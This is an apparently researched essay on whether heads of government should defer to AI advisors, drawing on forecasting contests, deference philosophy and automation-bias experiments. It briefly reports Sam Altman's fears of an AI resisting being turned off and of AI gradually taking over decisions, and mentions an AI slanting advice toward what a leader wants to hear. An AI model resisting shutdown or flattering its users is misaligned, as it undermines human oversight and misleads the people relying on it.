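Berlin repeated a story about Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister. When asked what principle he used to decide whether to go to war, Salisbury said that he looked at the sky to decide whether to take an umbrella. Berlin conceded that this would be too subjective if a reliable science of political weather-forecasting existed, but he thought such a science was very far off. For some questions, AI forecasts now match those of the best human forecasters.

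The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer contest and a human was second (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). No AI had won before. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

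Luck can decide a fifty-question contest, so a direct comparison of teams is better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
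| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores depend on the probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is roughly 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability for the actual outcome and p is the professionals'. If the professionals gave it 70 percent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8 percent. The summer gap could easily be chance (p-value 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

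Results from ForecastBench, another test, suggest the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But these superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation.

A president who opens an ordinary chatbot may not get forecasts this good. The leading systems are slower and more expensive than a chatbot because they put a model through a long research process. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. Newer models would probably do better, but a leader still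 needs to know which system she is using.

### What forecasting scores leave out

A forecasting score measures whether someone gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not. This requires questions with clear answers and a deadline. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events due between January and May. Such a tournament could include a question about whether a ceasefire will still hold on 1 May, but not one about whether it will leave the region safer in thirty years, which the president may care about more.

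She also needs to compare two futures, only one of which will happen. If she accepts the ceasefire, nobody will be able to check the AI's estimate that fighting on would have killed 8,000 people, though the AI's record on other questions gives her some reason to trust it.

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, who are given their questions and usually can't influence the answers, the president has to work out which questions matter, and her actions change the answers. An AI might give the ceasefire a 35 percent chance of passing in parliament. If she then spends a week persuading doubtful members and it passes, the forecast may still have been good when the AI made it. If she had given up because of the forecast, the ceasefire would have failed and the forecast would have looked more accurate.

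## The argument for following a better advisor

Forecasting is only one part of political judgement. But suppose an AI advisor also came to make better choices than the leader it advises. There is then a simple argument that she should stop overriding it:

1. In some class of decisions, such as trade disputes, the advisor's choices turn out better than the leader's own.
2. The leader has good reason to believe this.
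3. If she overrides the advisor whenever she disagrees with it, she will therefore get worse results on average.
4. A leader owes her citizens the best result she can expect to get.
5. She should therefore follow the advisor throughout that class of decisions.

The argument requires the advisor to be better than the leader, but it doesn't require the advisor to be perfect or the leader to be lazy. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in one of the premises or in the last step.

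### What a disagreement tells the leader

The claim that overriding the AI makes results worse is easiest to check with a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to accept a ceasefire. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the leader 70 percent, and that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Over 100 decisions, only the AI is right in 27 (0.9 × 0.3) and only the leader is right in 7 (0.7 × 0.1), so she is right in about 21 percent of their 34 disagreements. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, her share falls to about 2 percent (0.7 out of 30.4).

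She could still beat the AI if she could tell the 7 cases where she is right from the 27 where she is wrong. Suppose she trusts an old ambassador, who objects to the AI's advice in 80 percent of the disagreements where she is right and in 20 percent of those where she is wrong. If she overrides the AI whenever they disagree and he objects, she rescues 5.6 decisions in 100 and spoils 5.4, so consulting him barely helps. With the 99 percent AI, she rescues 0.56 and spoils 5.9, a net loss of more than five good decisions in every 100, even though his judgement is as good as before. An objection justifies overriding the weaker AI only if it is about 4 times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, and the stronger AI only if it is about 42 times as likely.

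In practice the leader's and the AI's errors will probably overlap. Both may work from the same intelligence reports, and she may have formed her view after reading an AI summary of them. The table keeps their accuracy at 70 and 90 percent and changes only the overlap.

| How their errors overlap | They disagree | She is right when they disagree | Both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
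| Never wrong together | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Independent | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| Both wrong in 6 cases out of 100 | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| AI is wrong only when she is too | 20% | 0% | 12.5% |

Following the AI gives her 20 more right answers per 100 decisions than following her own view, because it is right 90 times and she is right 70 times. This is true however much their errors overlap. But if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, its agreement should reassure her much less.

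Information that only she has makes a bigger difference. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 decisions she knows something the AI does not, perhaps that a general has privately told her he will disobey. In those ten she is right 95 percent of the time and the AI only 60 percent. The AI can still be right 90 percent of the time overall if it gets 84 of the other 90 decisions right. By following it everywhere except in those ten, she raises the expected number of right decisions from 90 to 93.5. She could instead tell the AI what the general said and ask again, but she may have promised to keep the conversation secret, or have only an impression that she can't put into words.

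The arithmetic also assumes that every mistake is equally bad. The leader makes 30 mistakes per 100 decisions and the AI makes 10, so following the AI gives worse results if its mistakes do, on average, more than three times as much damage as the leader's. An AI with the better record could still be the worse advisor if it handles tariffs well but misreads a rare nuclear crisis.

### What experiments found

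People who have the final say over an AI's advice often make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The pair did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better than the person, and beat both by 0.46 when the person was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, roughly as a leader would.

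Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI 90 percent. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, a leader is worst at judging when to override the AI in the areas where she most needs its advice.

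Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but later ones with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

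The results behind these averages varied very widely between experiments, and the tasks were ones on which researchers could score performance. The averages are good evidence that a person with a veto can worsen the results of a better system. They are weaker evidence about a ceasefire, where there is no known right answer to score against and the person with the veto may know things the system doesn't.

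### Should the advice replace her own reasons?

Some philosophers think that a person who recognises a better judge should stop weighing the matter herself. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out his view that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its commands than by deciding for themselves. The command then overrides their contrary reasons instead of being weighed against them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late, and Zagzebski thinks we should treat an expert's testimony the same way.

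Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main support for this view the track record argument. Raz imagines making up his own mind first and then giving the authority's view some extra weight. Sometimes the extra weight will not be enough to change his mind, and in those cases he will still make mistakes at his own, higher rate. He can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace his. If anything, Raz underestimates how often he would be wrong when he and the authority disagree. In the example above, the leader is wrong in 30 percent of all decisions but in 79 percent of the ones where she and the AI disagree.

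Zagzebski also describes an experiment with coloured lights. A green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People bet on green only 75 percent of the time, as if they could tell when red was coming. If they can't, they are right 62.5 percent of the time.

Lackey objects that a person who has set aside her own reasons can no longer recognise a terrible recommendation. Zagzebski answers that if a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can stop regarding him as an authority. But the order sounds mad only because of what you already know about pills, and Lackey points out that using this knowledge is just weighing the evidence. Likewise, a president whose AI advisor recommends arresting the opposition needs reasons of her own to see that something has gone wrong.

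Lackey also argues that the track record argument doesn't require anyone to give up her own reasons. A leader who keeps them but always lets the AI's advice outweigh them gets the same results as one who gives them up. She could do better by following the AI except when she knows that it is wrong. Raz excludes this possibility by assuming that there is "no other relevant information available", but a leader often has other relevant information.

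This reply works better against replacing one's reasons than against following the advice. People are often certain but wrong, and the people in the hotel-review experiment presumably overrode the AI when they thought they knew better. An exception for cases where the leader "knows" the AI is wrong helps only if her sense of knowing is reliable, and if the AI is very good, that sense has to be extremely reliable. Hexsel, who defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's view, allows people to disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

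Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tries to define the exceptions for AI. Lange thinks that the objections to replacing one's own reasons grow stronger with AI, partly because its reasoning is often opaque and it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI.
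- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer. This rule is sensible for a radiologist whose software has been through clinical trials. A head of government who followed it would rarely defer, because hardly any strategic questions fall in areas where anyone has validated an advisor.

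### A thin track record

To know that an AI chooses better than she does, a leader would need a record of its past recommendations, but strategic decisions are too few to provide a good one. Suppose an AI advisor was right in 9 of the last 10 foreign crises. An advisor that is right only 70 percent of the time would do at least that well about 15 percent of the time, so a leader who is herself right 70 percent of the time could not rule out that the AI is no better than she is. To show at the usual 5 percent level that an advisor is right at least 99 percent of the time, it would have to be right about 300 times in a row, and no head of government faces that many crises.

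The decisions also differ from one another. Success in ten tariff disputes is weak evidence that the advisor can handle a naval blockade, and the developer may have replaced the model since the last dispute. Leaders often can't tell whether a past recommendation was right, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. They can check an advisor's forecasts much more easily than its choices, but good forecasts show only that the advisor is good at one part of the job.

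In a 2006 article, which Kirby quotes, Raz wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". On this view, if a leader cannot form a reliable belief that the AI is better, it has no legitimate authority over her, even if it is better. Kirby finds other passages in Raz that suggest the opposite, so it is uncertain whether Raz would have held this view.

But the thin record counts against the leader too, since she has handled no more crises than the AI has, and Tetlock's experts show that confidence in one's own foresight is weak evidence of accuracy. A defender of deference can fairly reply that the leader doesn't need proof that the AI is right 99 percent of the time, only some reason to think it is better than she is. For frequent decisions with quick results, such as responding to tariff changes, she might well have such a reason. For the rare decisions that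 matter most, she has to guess which of two unproven judges is better. The premise that she has good reason to think the AI is better is weakest for these decisions, which is easy to miss when a general argument for deference covers both tariffs and wars.

### What makes the advisor boss?

Even if the leader somehow knows that the AI's judgement is better than hers, she may owe her citizens more than the best expected result. Which result is best depends on a ranking of values, which she and her voters may not want to take from an AI. Raz also allowed for cases where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, though he had in mind individuals running their own lives. A president deciding whether to send other people's children to war can't claim that right for herself, but a nation might claim it for its own choices.

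In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) makes a different objection to rule by those who know best. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones those are, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. A justification for power has to be acceptable to people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, and many of them will reasonably doubt that the supposed expert is an expert.

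Estlund had put the same question to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought economists should have more say. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a better reply than "because there are more of us". If voters were choosing between an accurate AI and an ignorant crowd, many might agree with him. But Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedure tends to get things right, in a way that people with different views can accept. He doesn't think a majority's size or fairness is enough. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could choose governments by flipping a coin. He compares democratic decisions to a jury's verdict, which binds a jailer even when it is wrong, because the trial included evidence, cross-examination and deliberation.

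Estlund's point defeats the claim that an AI should rule because it is right, but it doesn't defeat the argument for following one, at least not directly, because the leader stays boss and chooses to take the advice. Nobody thinks a prime minister loses her authority by listening to a good economist. The jury comparison is harder to answer. If jurors secretly returned whatever verdict a computer recommended, they might convict fewer innocent people, but the defendant could fairly complain that he didn't get the trial he was promised. Citizens who elected a leader to exercise her judgement could make a similar complaint. She could meet much of it by telling voters before the election that she intended to follow the AI. So the premise that she owes them the best expected result is partly true, but she also owes them a decision made in the way they were led to expect.

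### From one decision to a policy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known example of a leader in this position. At a conference on bank capital rules in July 2025, someone in the audience asked what kept him up at night. He described three fears, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Two were an enemy getting superintelligence first and an AI resisting being turned off. In the third, which he found harder to imagine, AI models "accidentally take over the world" without anyone meaning harm, because people rely on systems they can't understand.

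Altman illustrated this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer together played better than either alone, with the computer offering moves and the human picking one. Then the computers improved until the human only made the team worse. Altman said this took two or three months. It took years, but he is right about the outcome. He then imagined a future president who gets the best results by doing whatever "ChatGPT-7" recommends, without fully understanding why. He also imagined putting the same system in charge of OpenAI because he could no longer run it better himself. "That might be the right decision in any individual case," he said, but society would have handed over much of its decision-making.

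Altman sells the product in his example, and the example makes it look good. Chess suits his point unusually well, because every game has a clear result and computers have played millions of them, so nobody doubts which player is better. But he noticed something the numbered argument leaves out. The argument compares two ways of making a decision and assumes the leader's ability is fixed, though it may change if she follows the advisor for ten years.

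Her own judgement is also one of the few ways she can check the AI. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, because the world has changed or someone has tampered with the AI. A leader who is still right 70 percent of the time, and who forms her own view before reading the advice, will disagree with it in 46 percent of decisions instead of 34 percent. This is a faint warning, because she would need around a hundred decisions to be fairly sure that the rate had changed. In practice, she would be more likely to notice one glaring mistake.

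Now suppose that after years of deferring, her judgement is no better than a coin toss. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it half the time whether it is right in 90 percent of cases, 60 percent or none, so she can no longer use her disagreements to judge how reliable it is. Lackey describes a similar loss for anyone who stops trusting an authority after years of relying on it. Such a person has ignored other evidence and has little left to reason with.

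The last step of the argument fails here. The premises may show that following the AI is the best choice in each decision, given her current abilities and its current accuracy. They don't show that always following it is the best policy, because the policy can change her abilities and her chance of finding out that the AI has got worse. Nor do they show that she should stop forming a view. She could work out and record her own answer first, then follow the AI anyway, and lose only the time this takes. But on any given day she expects to follow the AI whatever she concludes, so the hour she spends on her own answer will look wasted.

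## Why people stop checking advice that is usually right

An AI's recommendation is usually right, so an hour spent checking it rarely changes anything. Psychologists have studied how people respond to reliable advice since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. Nobody has run such an experiment on a head of government, so the case for expecting leaders to behave the same way depends on how closely their situation resembles that of a pilot or doctor.

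### How checking lapses

Suppose an official needs three hours to check a recommendation properly and catches four out of five bad ones. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a hundred checks take 300 hours and catch four errors on average, or one for every 75 hours of work. If the AI improves to 99 percent, the same 300 hours catch 0.8 errors on average, or one for every 375 hours, and the official has a 45 percent chance of finding no errors at all.

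The official will probably conclude that checking is a waste of time. He may be right, depending on how serious the errors would be. Preventing a war would easily justify 375 hours of checking, while preventing a badly drafted tariff notice might not. But he mostly learns from experience how often a check finds something, and learns little about how bad the worst error could be.

An official who finds that an AI's advice is usually right turns his attention to the other papers he always has to read. Once he reads the AI's recommendations less closely, he notices fewer of its errors, so its record looks better to him than it is. A pilot who misses a fault often finds out within minutes, but a government that follows bad advice on sanctions may not find out for years, and can easily blame the failure on something else.

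Leaving a machine alone is sometimes the right policy. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer does better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy can judge that computer on many nearly identical launches, and no leader has a record like that for an AI advisor.

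### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias can take the form of what psychologists call errors of commission or errors of omission. A president makes an error of commission if she expels an ambassador because her AI advisor misread an intercepted message, and an error of omission if she overlooks a troop build-up that the AI left out of her morning summary.

The classic experiment on both is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and map were always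 right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the detailed results, from which these percentages follow:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | – |
| Responded correctly to the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 94% | 82% |
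| Responded correctly over all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

On average, the aid was useful because it helped with the 88 ordinary events more than it hurt with the other twelve. But it also led the students to make errors they rarely made without it. If those twelve events had been the ones that could crash the aircraft, the students would have been safer with the gauges alone.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable. Their errors were more closely connected with a feeling that the job was no longer theirs. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task followed more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). In an interview for Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka explained that people like to take short cuts. The article also lists social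 loafing, the habit of making less effort when others share a task, and a tendency to obey computers as if they were authority figures. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, too much trust, and so points to remedies such as training that leave other causes alone. A leader who sincerely says she doesn't trust her AI advisor very much may still follow its mistakes.

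Professional pilots made similar errors. On simulated flights, the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, but afterwards said on a questionnaire that such an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A second reader may not help much either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. Telling people that they must verify the aid's directions made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. People who heard the two kinds of error explained in advance followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with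 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

This is a warning to any government that counts review by a ministry and a prime minister as two checks on an AI's recommendation. A ministry does add more than a second student at the same screen, because it has its own sources and often its own reasons to disagree. But the students could have caught every error by looking at the gauges, and no leader has an instrument that is always right. Errors of omission are especially hard for a leader to catch, because a summary that leaves something out looks just like a complete one.

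### What steady reliability does

An aid that fails now and then keeps people alert. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave one group an automated system whose reliability stayed constant and another group a system whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at noticing when the automation failed. When people had nothing to do except monitor the system, both groups noticed nearly all the failures. Constant reliability therefore made people miss more failures only when they had other tasks to attend to, as leaders nearly always do.

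Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on automation when its accuracy was constantly high than when its accuracy varied. Because this compares steady systems with unsteady ones, it doesn't show that better systems make people more careless, though it is often read that way. A steadily mediocre system might do the same harm.

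The review also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. A leader's work is closer to this than to watching gauges. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load is the common factor, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people acted on wrong alerts and missed errors that the software didn't flag, and neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference. Correct alerts still prevented a great many prescribing errors. The evidence in the review is also incomplete, since few of the studies tested whether their error rates differed significantly from those of people working without automation.

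Researchers who ran an experiment with recruiters claimed that those with a worse AI did better than those with a better one because they stayed attentive. Collins doubts this in *Human-AI collaboration*. One version of the result only just reached statistical significance, and only after the researchers added further controls. Collins is also unsure what caused the result and whether it would replicate.

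Experience gives some protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

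| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong, although they had the image in front of them. The experiment doesn't show that the ten correct suggestions caused this, because every group received them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also found automation bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is compatible with Skitka's finding that the right training can reduce one part of it.

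Most of this research predates chatbots, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model also made wrong diagnoses by following its advice. Unlike a warning light, a chatbot can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which may make the error more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

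### Cadets identifying aircraft

There is little evidence about people in national security jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who did the same experiment in 2022.

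Each participant saw ten aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail showed which side an aircraft was on. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After they answered, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisors as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

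Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. They counted participants as following wrong advice when they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and as showing algorithm aversion whenever they failed to switch to the AI's correct answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
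| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all trials, including those where the error was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The researchers tested only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to miss something the AI had failed to mention.

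The cadets seem to have rightly paid attention to how well the advisor had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it was well tested as when it was still in testing, while this made little difference to the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, and among the public it was the other way round. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and lessons about AI explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

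The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, while the public was right 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in how the two groups treated advice remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. If knowing the subject protected the cadets, the result is less encouraging for heads of government, who cannot know well every subject they must decide on, from missile defence to milk subsidies.

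### People who reject good advice

People often reject good advice from machines, which is the best reason to doubt that leaders will gradually come to defer to AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overruled the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In their own experiment, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

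But the figure of about 45 percent probably exaggerates how often cadets rejected good advice. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues say they looked at trials in which it contradicted that answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of all rounds. At that rate, they would have received advice in about 519 of the easier rounds, close to the 516 trials in the table. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the AI.

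This problem doesn't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Only someone whose first answer was right could switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and the cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more chances to make this mistake.

Carragher and Hancock (2022) provide better evidence that people reject good advice. In five experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated system that was more than 90 percent accurate. The help improved their results, but they never did as well as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that people normally find easy, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions. So the same people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion during the same task. A leader who often overrides her advisor may still miss its mistakes.

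People may also be more willing to follow advice that fits what they already believe. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this selective adherence. Its experiments in the Netherlands compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no general tendency to defer to the algorithm. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A later sample of civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had just made them wary.

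Selective adherence is bad for fairness, but it seems to protect against wholesale deference, because a leader who follows only the advice she likes still has views of her own. This protection depends on the AI sometimes giving her advice she dislikes. If the AI slants its answers towards what she wants to hear, as in Egorov and Sonin's model, she could accept nearly all of them and still feel that she chooses freely.

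These experiments also tested people only briefly, on unfamiliar systems. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that monitoring got worse only after about 20 minutes. Someone who has just met an AI has little reason to rely on it, so early rejection is weak evidence of what the same person will do after a year of good advice. But this doesn't prove that reliance grows. A year of use could also teach a leader where the advisor tends to go wrong, and none of these experiments followed anyone for months.

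### How reliance could grow

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender, which is the outcome that worries people. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-assessment tool for chatbot users, summarises the distinction. A person who offloads hands over a particular task but keeps thinking about the problem, while a person who surrenders adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. A president who has an AI compare forty ceasefires and then questions the result is offloading. If she only glances at the policy it drafts before signing it, she has surrendered, at least on that decision.

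Chatbots may make it easier for people to surrender their judgement because they always have an answer ready. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. For a leader, admitting that nobody knows yet is often the first step towards waiting or asking someone else.

A person could move from offloading to surrender without ever deciding to. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple equation for this kind of drift. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). After each round of advice it changes as follows:

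next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is the fraction of the person's remaining independence that turns into reliance with each round of use, and δ is the fraction of existing reliance that decays.

If a president receives one AI briefing a week, with η = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and her reliance starts at zero, it rises to 0.05 after the first briefing. After the second it is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.10. It reaches 0.44 after 12 weeks and 0.80 after 52. It then levels off at η/(η + δ), or about 0.83, where each week's growth equals the amount that fades.

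These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured η or δ for a leader. The result depends heavily on them:

| Growth (η) | Decay (δ) | After 12 weeks | After 52 weeks | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row could describe a leader with strong algorithm aversion, who uses the advisor every week and never comes to depend on it. The equation therefore predicts that leaders will defer only if reliance grows with use much faster than it fades.

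Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it leaves out important things. With fixed numbers, reliance grows at the same rate whether the advice turns out well or badly. A real president might lose most of her trust in an afternoon if the AI embarrassed her in public. But the effect might not last unless the blunder also changed her habits. If it cut her reliance from 0.80 to 0.20 and she went on using the advisor as before, the numbers in the first row would bring her back above 0.50 in 11 weeks. If she stopped using the advisor altogether, so that her reliance no longer grew and decayed at the same rate as before, it would still take 69 weeks to fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

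The equation also shows why a single check at adoption can't limit how much people will rely on an AI advisor later. Suppose a government tests its staff in the fourth week and finds that they follow the AI 18 percent of the time, as the first row implies. If the AI is wrong in 5 decisions out of 100, they will act on about one of those errors. Even if the test was perfectly accurate, the same staff using the same AI would act on four of them by the end of the year.

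## Fear of blame as a reason to follow the AI

An official may follow an AI's advice without trusting it. If he expects more blame for a mistake he made by rejecting its advice than for one he made by following it, following is safer for his career even when he thinks the advice is wrong. This is blame avoidance, which means choosing the option that is easiest to defend afterwards, even if another seems better.

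### Why politicians avoid blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or join whichever side is winning. Weaver also noticed that they give up discretion even when using it could win them credit. A government that ties pensions to inflation by a fixed formula, for example, avoids a yearly argument but loses the chance to announce a generous rise.

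Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2010), finds the same behaviour at every level of government. Boerbaitz, in a review also called *The Blame Game*, describes Hood's three strategies. Officials can manage how a failure looks, for instance by spinning the story. They can arrange for someone else to be formally responsible, or follow strict procedures so that nobody can fault what they did. An AI advisor helps with the last two, because an official can blame the company that built it and say that he followed its recommendation.

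Hood thinks blame can do some good because it helps establish who was responsible. Boerbaitz objects that motives are hard to prove, since a director who hands a decision to an advisory board may want a better decision, protection from blame, or both. The same problem will arise with AI, because a minister will sign the same papers whether she follows an AI advisor out of trust or out of fear of blame.

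### How sure an official must be

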